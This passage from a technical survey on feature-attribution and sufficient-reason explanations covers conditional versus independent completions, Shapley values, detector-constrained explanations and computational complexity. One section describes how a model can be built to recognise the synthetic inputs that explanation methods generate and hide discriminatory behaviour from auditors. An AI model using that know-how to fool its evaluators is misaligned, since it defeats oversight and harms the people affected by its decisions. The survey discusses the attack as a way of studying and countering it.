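| 3 | false | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 4 | false | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | true | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The set {1, 2, 5} is a strict explanation. With features 1 and 5 fixed, the prediction changes only if features 2, 3 and 4 are all true, so {1, 5} keeps the prediction on seven of its eight completions. Izza and Marques-Silva therefore drop feature 2, because the resulting precision of 0.875 is above their threshold of 0.85.

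We can calculate precision under two other distributions from the numbers in the example. One treats the features as independent but keeps each feature's overall frequency under the model. The other is the model's joint distribution.

| Fixed features | Uniform | Model's frequencies, independent | Model's joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.563 | 0.185 | 0.788 |
| {2, 5} | 0.75 | 0.730 | 0.994 |
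| {1, 5} | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.998 |
| {1, 2, 5} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.95, an explanation needs three features under either independent distribution but only two under the joint distribution. Replacing the uniform distribution with the correct feature frequencies moves the precision of every incomplete set further from its value under the joint distribution. This happens because the positive class is rare, so values typical of the negative class dominate the frequencies. For example, feature 2 is true in 86% of all cases, and the independent distribution with the correct frequencies keeps it at 86% whatever the other features are. But among cases where features 1 and 5 are both true, the positive class has a probability of 99%, and feature 2 is true in only 6%.

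Here the classifier's score and the distribution come from the same joint model, so the expected prediction, which is the average score over all completions, equals the probability of the class given only the fixed features. For {1, 5} that probability is 0.991, so the inequality guarantees a precision of at least 0.982, close to the true 0.998.

Izza and Marques-Silva tested their method on ten datasets. With δ = 0.95 and a target of at most seven features, the average explanation shrank from 10.7 features to 5.1 on a mushroom dataset and from 12.1 to 5.5 on a chess dataset. Average precision was 0.965 on the mushroom dataset and 0.979 on the chess dataset, with every combination of feature values counted equally. If the running example is typical, the joint distributions of these classifiers would have allowed even shorter explanations.

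The usual justification for the uniform distribution, that nobody knows the real one, is weaker for this kind of model. The counting method that Izza and Marques-Silva use could also be adapted. The free features are independent within each class, so the method could add up the probabilities of completions instead of counting them, do this once for each class, and take a weighted average of the two results. For {1, 5}, the weights would be 0.991 and 0.009.

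The joint distribution in a naive Bayes model is still only an approximation of the data, because it assumes that features are independent within each class. Real features are often correlated within a class, and a classifier can predict well while getting those correlations wrong. A precision of 0.998 under the model's distribution may therefore be too high for real cases. Izza and Marques-Silva describe a choice between their own guarantees, which are provable but assume uniform features, and those of Wang and colleagues, which refer to the data but come from a heuristic search.

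### Newer methods mostly keep independence

In February 2026, Bassan and colleagues cited the work of Wang and colleagues as one origin of probabilistic explanations, and defined their own version for any distribution the user specifies. Algorithms do not yet handle every distribution this definition allows. The input-centred distribution that Koriche and colleagues used in September 2026 changes each feature independently, and the method that Koriche and Bounia published in November 2026 requires a product distribution.

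The second method looks for features that explain a model's decisions in general instead of a single decision. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, the criminal-justice dataset, the best three features it finds are whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences, and whether they are under 25. These features define eight groups, two of which require a person to be both over 31 and under 25. The product distribution gives these two groups a positive probability, so the explanation's score depends partly on how the network classifies people who cannot exist.

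Koriche and Bounia consider independence reasonable for many tabular tasks but acknowledge that it misses the complex dependencies in real data. They name Bayesian networks and probabilistic circuits as the next step, and note that Heidari and Khardon recently extended one of Koriche and Bounia's underlying algorithms to Bayesian networks with binary features. Wang and colleagues had already used probabilistic circuits in 2021, for single decisions and without a guarantee of finding the best set. Koriche and Bounia can guarantee a nearly optimal set with high probability, but only if the features are independent. They describe the same task for correlated features as an open challenge.

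## Whether completions should follow the data or only test the model

Conditional and independent completions can disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't use explains its decision. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model has two binary features and returns the first one, so f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The decision being explained is f(1, 1) = 1.

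| Fixed features | Precision with independent completions | Precision with conditional completions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With conditional completions, x2 = 1 guarantees x1 = 1, so {x2} explains the decision as well as {x1} does. With independent completions, fixing x2 has no effect on x1. The results still differ at δ = 1, because {x2} also becomes a sufficient reason if we treat x1 = x2 as a domain constraint, following Gorji and Rubin's approach.

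Both answers are useful. Suppose x1 means that an applicant has a job, x2 means that the applicant has a payslip, and a bank approves everyone with a job and no one else. As the conditional answer implies, someone who sees only the payslips can predict every decision about real applicants. The independent answer correctly implies that the bank would still refuse an unemployed person who forged a payslip, and that deleting the payslip field from the application form would change no decisions.

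Under a product distribution, fixing a feature the model does not read never changes precision, because it affects neither the other features nor the model's output. A subset-minimal explanation therefore never contains such a feature, but it can if completions are conditional.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about Shapley values, the basis of SHAP scores. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is fixed, averaged over all orders of fixing the features. For "conditional" values, the free features are drawn from their distribution given the fixed ones, while for "interventional" values they are drawn independently of the fixed ones. In the copied-feature example, x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0 with interventional values, and each gets 0.25 with conditional values.

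At least one argument in that dispute does not apply to sufficient sets. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that counting a redundant copy as a separate feature changes the conditional scores of the other features. With sufficient sets, a copy adds new explanations, such as {x2}, but does not change the precision of any existing set.

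### The case for realistic completions

The argument for following the data has three premises: models learn only from realistic inputs, their behaviour on other inputs is close to arbitrary, and people who ask for explanations care about realistic cases.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) defend the first two in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They study text classifiers, for which a common test of sufficiency keeps some of the words, replaces the rest with a neutral symbol, and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Suppose we train a model to judge the sentiment of single words, and explain each judgement by comparing the model's output on the word with its output on the neutral symbol. The training data never contained that symbol, so the output on it depends largely on the model's initial weights and other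 details of training. But readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call explanations "socially misaligned" when they convey something other than what people expect. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) apply the idea to formal explanations in *Hard to Explain*.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* by Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) shows in an experiment how unrealistic inputs can distort an explanation. They generated data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, and a detector learned to flag these outliers perfectly. To explain an outlier, the usual Shapley method combines features from different points, and the detector flagged many of these mixtures as outliers too. As a result, the five odd features did not receive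 the five highest scores in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds with more noise. Conditional Shapley values produced far fewer errors.

Sufficient sets have the same problem. If we fix three readings of a normal point whose readings are all near 1, and copy the others from a random point, about half of the completions will have readings near 0 that conflict with the fixed ones. If the detector flags all of these conflicting completions, the three readings have a precision of about 0.5, although 99% of real points with those three readings are normal.

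However, behaviour with an arbitrary origin is still the model's behaviour. Hase and colleagues accept that, for a given trained model, replacing the words certainly caused the drop in confidence. The second premise is also weaker for simple models. The loan rule refuses an employed applicant with neither a payslip nor a home because someone wrote it that way, however rare such applicants are.

Changing the training can make the first premise false. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of its words replaced and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. But it produces a new model, so it can't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

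Li and Ting (2025) build the third premise into a definition in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. They count a feature's score as valid only if it comes from unmodified data, without any synthetic inputs. They accept that other methods aim to understand the model over its whole input space, but say that this has "limited practical applications". Audits and security tests are practical applications, though, and Li and Ting's method would help little in finding out which features a model uses. It scores a feature by how much more typical its value is of inputs in the predicted class than of other inputs. In the copied-feature example, x1 and x2 get the same score, and the scores would not change if the model used x2 instead.

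### The case for breaking correlations

Janzing and colleagues start by distinguishing an applicant's real characteristics from the values entered into the model. The real characteristics may influence each other, but only the entered values cause the output. To find out what entering x2 = 1 does, we should set that value and let the other inputs vary as they normally do. Entering a payslip on a form does not change whether the applicant has a job, even though seeing a payslip is evidence that they have one.

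This argument does not justify a product distribution, because the free features stay correlated with each other. In the previous section's example, the rule is "x1 or x2" and one feature is a copy of the other. The empty set then has a precision of 0.9, the same as with conditional completions, while a product distribution gives 0.99.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested the two kinds of Shapley values on loan data. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by their scores, and reset up to ten features to their averages in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result nearly follows from the definitions, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in the model's output from resetting that feature to its average.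 The test also assumes that applicants can change each feature separately, which they often can't.

### A protected feature and its proxy

Let x1 be a protected feature, such as sex, and let x2 be a proxy that always matches it. Model A returns x1 and model B returns x2, so they give the same decision for every real person.

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features can reverse it. They proved that a decision is biased exactly when each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. Their proof allows every combination of feature values. Under that assumption, the only sufficient reason for model A's decision on the input (1,1) is {x1}, so the decision is biased. For model B's decision on the same input, the only sufficient reason is {x2}, so that decision is unbiased.

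If completions must respect x1 = x2, both models have the same two reasons, {x1} and {x2}, and the test finds no bias in either. The constraint excludes the input that would expose model A, in which sex changes and the proxy does not. Realistic completions can therefore hide the direct use of a protected feature, even when the proxy is imperfect. If the proxy matches sex for 96% of men and 96% of women, and there are equally many of each, {x2} has a conditional precision of 0.96 for model A, so an explanation can leave out sex at δ = 0.95.

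Independent completions have the opposite weakness, because they don't show that model B's decisions follow sex exactly. Frye and colleagues created a similar case with census data. They trained a neural network to predict income, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional score for sex was zero. The two networks had similar conditional scores.

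Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to find hidden dependence of this kind. They trained a linear model of mortality on survey data from 25,535 people, without body mass index as an input. Body mass index still got a conditional value because it correlates with features the model did use. They add that ordinary correlation analysis can also identify these proxies.

An auditor can test directly whether the protected feature is sufficient by itself. For model B, {x1} has a conditional precision of 1, so sex alone predicts the decision. Reading the explanation a program returns isn't enough, because the program may return {x2} instead. To find out whether the model uses sex at all, the auditor has to change sex while keeping the proxy fixed, even if nobody in the data has that combination.

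### When the inputs change after deployment

Suppose the bank that approves everyone with a job starts serving a new group of applicants, and only 70% of those with a payslip have a job. The conditional precision of {job} stays at 1 because the model uses that feature, but that of {payslip} falls from 1 to 0.7 because having a payslip matched having a job only among the earlier applicants.

This does not make independent completions safe in general. In the original loan rule, they overstate the precision of employment alone if every home owner has a payslip. Only employment together with the payslip remains sufficient under every shift in the input distribution. The possibility that inputs will change is therefore a better reason to use strict explanations, which hold over all combinations, than to assume independence.

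*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) makes the choice depend on who wants the explanation and why. Someone who only wants to reconstruct a model's decision boundary may not mind impossible inputs, such as teenage grandmothers. Once a model is in use, users and regulators may also want to know how it treats hypothetical cases outside the data. This matters most when people can falsify their inputs, because the model may receive combinations that never occurred in the training data.

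### A model built to pass the test

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest company could exploit unrealistic inputs. Their model includes a detector that recognises the artificial inputs explanation methods create. The model applies a discriminatory classifier to inputs that look real and a harmless one to the rest.

On COMPAS, the discriminatory classifier used only race, and the harmless one used a made-up feature unrelated to race. With the version built to fool LIME, LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant in the test set. With the version built to fool SHAP, SHAP ranked a feature other than race first for 84% of them. That version also agreed with the discriminatory classifier on only 91% of real test cases, compared with 100% for the version built to fool LIME.

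The attack also works on sufficient sets. Suppose a model returns the protected feature x1 on inputs that look real and the unrelated feature x2 on all others. Each feature equals 1 half the time, and 1% of independent completions look real, whatever the values of x1 and x2. We want to explain the decision for a real person with x1 = x2 = 1.

| Fixed features | Precision with independent completions | Precision with conditional completions |
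|---|---|---|
| x1 (protected) | 0.505 | 1 |
| x2 (unrelated) | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |

At δ = 0.95, independent completions give the innocent explanation {x2}, while conditional completions expose the protected feature.

A strict explanation over all combinations can expose it too. If an input still looks real after we change only x1, the decision reverses, so every sufficient reason must contain x1. Finding strict explanations usually requires access to the model's internals, and Slack and colleagues consider customers and regulators who can only submit inputs. They can still change the protected feature in real applicants' data and see whether the decision changes.

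Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* to compare ways of scoring explanations. Their own metric, AXE, measures how well the features in an explanation predict the model's output, using only similar rows of real data. It scored the protected feature above the decoys for all ten attacked models. Two metrics that perturb the input failed in half of their tests.

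These decoys predicted the model's output much less well than the protected feature did. If the decoy were a perfect copy, AXE would score both equally. Two of the team's principles also conflict in the copied-feature example. One requires different explanations for models A and B because they reach similar predictions through different mechanisms, and the other requires similar explanations because the models behave the same on realistic inputs.

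### Logic does not avoid the choice

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) argue in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* that SHAP scores can mislead however accurately we compute them. One of their examples has two yes-or-no features and a numerical output. If x1 = 1, the output is 1. If x1 = 0, the output is 1.5 when x2 = 1 and −0.5 when x2 = 0. For the input (1,1), {x1} is the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed and 1.25 with x2 fixed. Fixing x1 raises the average by 0.25 if x2 is not yet fixed and lowers it by 0.25 if x2 is already fixed. The SHAP score of x1 is the average of these two changes, which is 0. The score of x2 is 0.25, although x2 has no effect on the output once x1 is fixed at 1.

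All four inputs are equally likely here, so the features are independent and the conditional and interventional scores are the same. Settling the dispute about correlations would therefore not fix this problem.

Létoffé and colleagues replace the average output with a value of 1 for sets that are sufficient reasons and 0 for all others. They call a score misleading if it is nonzero for a feature that appears in no subset-minimal sufficient reason, or zero for a feature that appears in one. But they define sufficient reasons in two ways, over the whole feature space or over a sample, which may be the training data. In the copied-feature example, the corrected scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2 over the whole space. Over the training data, {x2} is also a sufficient reason, and each feature gets 0.5. Whether a nonzero score for x2 is misleading therefore still depends on the disputed choice of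 which inputs to count.

### Whether to report both

Chen and colleagues conclude that neither kind of completion is right for every purpose. The loan applicants in their example need to know about the bank's model, while a biologist may care about the genes behind a disease and see the model only as a tool. To test the biologist's case, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use one gene from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. However, interventional values worked about as well with a model trained to spread its weight over correlated genes, and this approach took seconds instead of hours. The conditional values had compensated for the first model's selection of genes, which is useful to a biologist but does not explain that model.

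Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Some researchers present both answers. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the score to separate the model's behaviour from the dependencies between features, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares both kinds of values on four census prediction tasks.

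A single compromise distribution is less promising. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes interventional values that use only realistic inputs. For sufficient sets, we could similarly draw the free features independently and discard unrealistic completions. In the copied-feature example, this leaves {x2} with one completion, (1,1), and a precision of 1, the same result as under the conditional distribution.

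Reporting both precisions for a set keeps information that a compromise loses. High conditional precision with low independent precision, as for {x2} in the copied-feature example, suggests that the set predicts the decision partly through features outside it. Low conditional precision with high independent precision, as for {x2} in the disguised model, suggests that the model behaves differently on unrealistic inputs. This may be deliberate, but a neural network built with no intent to deceive can also behave strangely on such inputs, so the pattern is a reason to investigate, not proof of fraud.

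We could also require one set to pass both tests. At δ = 0.95, this gives {x1} for the copied feature and {x1, x2} for the disguised model, so both explanations include the feature that determines decisions about real people. But for model B it gives only the proxy, and a reader would not learn that the decisions follow sex exactly. Passing both tests can also require more features. In the correlated loan population, employment alone passes the conditional test but not the independent one, so the set must also include the payslip. That extra condition answers an engineer's question about whether the model checks payslips, but it adds little for an applicant who wants a short and reliable account of how the bank treats people like them.

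## The computing cost of leaving out unrealistic inputs

Restricting completions to realistic inputs can make explanations much harder to compute. A small decision tree may be enough to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. But to test its explanations only on realistic images, we also need a way to recognise whether an image shows a 0 or a 1 rather than a cat or random dots, which may take a neural network. Amir and colleagues use this example to ask how much of the difficulty of computing an explanation comes from the classifier and how much from the description of realistic inputs.

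They pair the classifier f with a detector π, a second model that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A completion counts only if π accepts it, so S is a sufficient reason for the decision on x if

f(z) = f(x) for every completion z of S with π(z) = 1.

This is Gorji and Rubin's definition with a trained model in place of a written constraint. If π accepts every input, the sufficient reasons are the ordinary ones. Explaining a classifier paired with a detector is therefore at least as hard as explaining the classifier alone, provided the class of detectors includes one that accepts every input.

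### Why the detector sets a minimum cost

Less obviously, explaining pairs is also at least as hard as explaining a single model of the detector's kind. To prove this, Amir and colleagues show how to turn any method for explaining pairs into a method for explaining such a model. Suppose we want to explain the decision of a model g on x, where g belongs to the class that supplies the detectors. We build this pair:

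- The classifier f outputs 1 for x and 0 for every other input.
- The detector π accepts exactly the inputs on which g's decision differs from g(x).

A set S fails for the pair if π accepts one of its completions and f gives that completion a different output from x. Since π does not accept x, and f gives every other input a different output from x, S fails for the pair exactly when π accepts one of its completions. This happens exactly when one of its completions changes g's decision, which is when S fails for g.

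We can check this with the loan rule as g and the approved application (1,1,0). Here f recognises only (1,1,0), and π accepts only the three refused applications. The set {x1} fails because π accepts its completion (1,0,0), while {x1, x2} passes because π accepts neither of its completions. The loan rule on its own gives the same results, even though f contains no part of that rule.

The argument requires the classifier class to contain, for every input, a model that recognises only that input. It also requires the detector class to allow negation, because π is "not g" when g(x) = 1. The printed theorem assigns these conditions to the opposite classes, but the proof uses them as stated here. All the models that Amir and colleagues study meet both conditions.

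In this construction π rejects x, so the input we are explaining counts as unrealistic, which is slightly odd. With neural networks we can make π accept x as well. This does not change which explanations are sufficient, because x cannot be a counterexample to its own explanation.

### What a neural-network detector costs

Amir and colleagues apply the result to free binary decision diagrams and perceptrons, two kinds of simple classifier. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can merge, and no path through it tests the same feature twice. A perceptron is a linear classifier. The table gives the difficulty of three tasks for each classifier, alone and with a neural network as the detector.

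| Task | Diagram alone | Diagram with detector | Perceptron alone | Perceptron with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that reverses the decision | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ2P-complete | polynomial time | Σ2P-complete |
| Count the completions that reverse the decision | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

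The class #P contains problems that count the cases satisfying an easily checked condition. Σ2P contains problems that ask whether some choice works in every case, where there may be too many choices and cases to list. Finding a smallest sufficient reason has this form, since we choose a set of features and then need every realistic way of filling in the other features to give the same decision.

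For a diagram without a detector, choosing a set of features is difficult, but checking a given set is quick. With a neural-network detector, even checking one set may require a long search for a completion that reverses the decision and that the detector accepts. Adding the detector increases the difficulty most for the perceptron. Without it, the task takes little more than sorting the features by score, but with it, the task is as hard as it is for a neural network.

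If we divide the count in the last row by the number of completions that π accepts, we get one minus the precision when all realistic inputs are equally likely.

A neural network can simulate any polynomial-time computation, including another model combined with a detector. Amir and colleagues use this to show that if a model or its detector is a neural network, explaining the two together is never in a harder complexity class than explaining a neural network alone. Someone who chose a linear model or a tree because it is easy to explain may lose that advantage by adding a detector.

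### When a model can absorb its own detector

If the classifier and the detector are the same kind of model, we may be able to merge them into one model of that kind and use existing explanation methods. Amir and colleagues call a class of models "self-aligned" if it allows this merging in polynomial time. Their merging method, like Gorji and Rubin's, gives every unrealistic input the decision we are explaining.

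We can easily merge two neural networks by running them side by side and adding a few neurons to combine their outputs. The merged network is only slightly larger than the two together.

Decision trees allow it too. We attach a copy of the detector's tree to each leaf of f that would reverse the decision, and delete any test that repeats one earlier on the path. If each tree has 100 leaves, the combined tree has at most 10,000.

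Amir and colleagues' claim that the same holds for free binary decision diagrams is wrong unless P = NP. Their procedure removes repeated tests by following each path separately, and a diagram can have far more paths than nodes. For example, a diagram that checks whether an odd number of its 50 features equal 1 needs about 100 nodes but has about 10^15 paths.

No other procedure can repair the claim. Darwiche and Marquis (2002) note in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* that deciding whether two diagrams accept a common input is NP-complete if the diagrams test the features in different orders. Suppose one diagram is the classifier, the other is the detector, and the classifier rejects x. Both diagrams then accept any realistic input that reverses the decision, so even deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard. Without the detector, deciding whether any input reverses the decision takes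 polynomial time. Merging the diagrams does work if both test the features in the same fixed order. The mistake does not affect the results in the table, where the detector is a neural network.

Perceptrons cannot be combined with their own detectors into a single perceptron unless P = NP. A perceptron compares one weighted sum with one threshold, while a pair of perceptrons makes two such comparisons. For example, four features might add 4, 7, 9 and 12 to the sum when they equal 1. If the classifier approves sums of at most 16 and the detector accepts sums of at least 16, an input passes both only when its sum is exactly 16. When all four features equal 1, the sum is 32 and the classifier rejects the input.

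Without the detector, we can find the smallest change that leads to approval by switching off the largest numbers first. Here that means switching off 12 and 9, which leaves a total of 11, but the detector rejects that total. A realistic change has to leave exactly 16, for example by keeping 4 and 12. Finding numbers that add up to an exact target is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Amir and colleagues base their proof on it.

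Subset-sum problems are hard only if the numbers are very large. No subset of 1,000 whole numbers, each at most 100, can total more than 100,000, so a computer can quickly list every total that some subset produces. Explanations for a linear classifier with coarsely rounded weights may therefore be much easier to compute than the theorem suggests.

### Probabilities in place of a detector

A detector separates possible inputs from impossible ones, but a threshold below 1 also requires the probabilities of the possible inputs. Amir and colleagues leave this case to future work, though earlier research on Bayesian networks covers part of it.

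The hardest version is the original same-decision probability, the chance that a decision made on partial evidence would stay the same after further observations. According to *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020), deciding whether this probability exceeds a given value is complete for PP^PP, a class that contains NP^PP. The two PPs reflect two nested counts. For each possible set of further observations, we add up probabilities to see whether the hypothesis's probability stays above the decision threshold. We then add up the probabilities of all the sets of observations for which it does.

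Explaining a separate classifier does not require the inner count, because we can run f on each completion. Checking whether a set has precision at least δ under a Bayesian network is then in PP, and searching for a small set is in NP^PP. Wäldchen and colleagues found the same class for circuits under the uniform distribution. A realistic distribution therefore does not lead to a harder class for general classifiers, just as a detector does not for neural networks.

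In a naive Bayes model, the inner count is also easy. Each observation adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the hypothesis, so the decision depends on whether a sum reaches a threshold, as in a linear model. But we still have to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of observations that reach the threshold. The same kind of count makes exact precision intractable for linear models, so the same-decision probability remains hard to compute even for this simple network.

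### When the average prediction is easy to compute

Instead of precision, Wang and colleagues use expected prediction, which averages the model's score without applying a threshold to it. Whether we can compute this average quickly depends on the combination of model and distribution. The table combines results from *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) and *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020).

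| Model | Distribution | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | product | linear time |
| Decision tree, or a sum of trees | product | polynomial time |
| Logistic regression | uniform | #P-hard |
| Logistic regression | naive Bayes | NP-hard |
| Regression circuit | probabilistic circuit that splits the features in the same way | polynomial time |
| Regression circuit | probabilistic circuit that splits them differently | #P-hard |

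The average prediction of a linear regression is easy to compute because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so we need only the average of each feature. Logistic regression passes the same sum through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. Applying the curve to the average sum generally doesn't give the average probability, so we may have to consider every combination of feature values.

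A regression circuit is a network of sums and logical gates that outputs a number. Like a probabilistic circuit, it breaks the features into smaller and smaller groups. If both circuits use the same groups, we can compute the regression circuit's average output by solving each small problem once and combining the results. If the groups differ, the small problems don't match, and we can't combine them this way. Passing the output through the S-shaped logistic curve makes the average hard to compute even when the groups match, so Khosravi and colleagues approximate it from the mean, variance and similar quantities of the output before the curve is applied.

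Decision trees are far more tolerant of correlations. Path counting still works if we replace each count with a conditional probability:

precision of S = the sum of Pr(z follows the path | z_S = x_S) over all paths that lead to the decision on x.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a decision tree takes little more computation under a correlated distribution than under the uniform one, provided the probability of a partly specified input can be computed quickly. Naive Bayes models and probabilistic circuits are examples of distributions that allow this. In the first correlated loan population, fixing employment gives the path through home ownership a probability of 0.5. The path through no home, a job and a payslip has a probability of 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, so the total is 0.99, as before. Finding the smallest sufficient set is already hard under the uniform distribution.

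### Shapley values need every set at once

A Shapley value depends on the average prediction for every possible set of fixed features, so with 30 features there are about a billion averages. For product distributions, Van den Broeck and colleagues found a shortcut that makes computing Shapley values no harder than computing average predictions, apart from a polynomial factor.

The shortcut raises the probability that each feature takes its observed value from p to (p + z)/(1 + z), for some positive number z. With n features, the average output under these new probabilities satisfies

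(1 + z)^n × average output = v0 + v1·z + v2·z² + ... + vn·z^n,

where vk is the sum of the original average outputs over all sets of k fixed features. If we compute the left-hand side for n + 1 different values of z, we can solve for every vk, and the Shapley formula needs only these sums.

For example, suppose the rule is "x1 and x2", the input is (1,1), and each feature equals 1 half the time. The left-hand side is (0.5 + z)² = 0.25 + z + z². Its coefficients match the average outputs, which are 0.25 with nothing fixed, 0.5 with each single feature fixed (adding up to 1), and 1 with both fixed. For a model with 30 features, each score takes 60 averages instead of about a billion.

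Computing the Shapley values is also at least as hard as computing the average output, because the values of all the features add up to f(x) minus that average. Both are intractable for logistic regression.

The shortcut does not work when features are correlated. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional Shapley values are NP-hard to compute for naive Bayes distributions, even if the model simply returns the value of one feature, and #P-hard for distributions made up of a dataset's rows. In both cases, we can quickly compute the average prediction for any one set of fixed features. The difficulty comes from combining these averages over exponentially many sets.

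Under a product distribution, the denominator of the conditional probability, Pr(z_S = x_S), is a product with one factor for each fixed feature. In a naive Bayes model with two classes, it is the sum of two such products, one for each class, unless the class itself is fixed. Division by this sum can't be split into one factor per feature, so a computer can't build up the result one feature at a time.

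A Markov chain allows correlations without this problem. It puts the features in order and lets each depend directly only on the one before it. The probability of the fixed values is then a product in which each factor links one fixed feature to the next, so an algorithm can scan the features in order and store only the last fixed one. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, used such a scan to compute conditional Shapley values for decision trees in polynomial time. Their method also works if each feature depends on a few of its predecessors, but it suits readings taken over time better than a loan application, whose features have no natural order.

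### Breaking correlations saves the division

Interventional Shapley values avoid the division because they draw the free features without conditioning on the fixed ones. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) showed how much this helps for inputs drawn from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and influences each feature. This family includes product distributions, Markov chains and datasets. A naive Bayes model is the case where the state never changes. The table applies to decision trees.

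| Distribution | Precision of one set | Conditional Shapley values | Interventional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Markov chain | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes | polynomial time | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Rows of a dataset | polynomial time | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Hidden Markov model | polynomial time | #P-hard | polynomial time |

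This is a practical argument for interventional values, separate from the dispute about what an explanation should mean, and it has already influenced what people use. TreeSHAP's developers presented the popular program as a fast, exact method for decision trees, but Marzouk and de la Higuera report that it computes interventional values, not the conditional values in the original definition.

The speed also depends on how a model combines its parts. Marzouk and colleagues found that interventional values are easy to compute for an ensemble that adds up the outputs of its trees, but hard for one that takes a vote, even if the features are independent. A vote compares a sum with a threshold, and linear classifiers are hard for the same reason. For neural networks, the values are hard to compute even if a single reference input replaces the whole distribution. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025)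 identifies an exception. If a network's weights and signals take only two values, its Shapley values are tractable for any number of layers, provided the number of neurons per layer and the number of connections per neuron stay below fixed limits.

A distribution can therefore include correlations and still allow efficient computation. For a single set of fixed features, the probability of a partly specified input must be quick to compute, and the model must break into parts that match those of the distribution. Conditional Shapley values also require the probability of the fixed values to split into local factors, as it does in a chain.

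### Worst cases and actual running times

None of these results predicts how long a particular explanation will take to compute. The detector in the hardness proof accepts exactly the inputs that reverse another model's decision, and training on real data is not meant to produce a detector like that. Amir and colleagues note that their analysis covers only the worst case, and suggest that approximate detectors may need less computation. Extra constraints can also speed up a solver by ruling out completions early. The rules that Yu and colleagues learned from data sped up explanations for two of their three kinds of model.

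A polynomial-time computation can still be slow. For two circuits with 10,000 connections each, the bound from Khosravi and colleagues is about 100 million steps for one expected prediction, and a search for a good explanation requires many such predictions.

For thresholds below 1, we can often avoid exact computation by sampling completions. In a naive Bayes model, we draw a class according to its probability given the fixed features, then draw each free feature separately from its frequencies in that class. As under the uniform distribution, 879 completions are enough for a gap of 0.05, however strongly the features are correlated.

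Sampling cannot certify a strict explanation, which allows no exceptions. If one realistic completion in a million reverses the decision, 879 draws will almost certainly miss it, so certification still requires an exact search through the inputs the detector accepts.

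## Explanations of a whole model: what independence makes easy

An auditor may care less about one applicant than about which features are enough to predict a model's decisions in general. Bassan and colleagues measure this by averaging precision over all inputs. The global sufficiency of a feature set S is

G(S) = the average of Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) over inputs x drawn from D,

where the completions z come from the same distribution D. In other words, we pick a random applicant, then a second random applicant with the same values on S. G(S) is the probability that the two get the same decision.

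The loan rule approves an application if (x1 and x2) or x3. Under the uniform distribution, it gives these values:

| Fixed features | Precision for the approval of (1,1,0) | Global sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| x1 (job) or x2 (payslip) | 0.75 | 0.563 |
| x3 (home) | 0.25 | 0.813 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 0.625 |
| x1, x3 or x2, x3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 | 1 |

Home ownership is the worst single feature for explaining this approval, since the applicant has no home, but it is the best one for explaining the model as a whole. The rule approves every home owner and refuses three quarters of other applicants. The job and the payslip together guarantee this approval, but for applicants who lack either one, the decision depends on whether they own a home.

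Global sufficiency is lower than the accuracy of always guessing the most common decision. If the bank approves 90% of the applicants who share certain values, two of them chosen at random get the same decision with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while always guessing approval is right 90% of the time.

### Adding a feature never hurts on average

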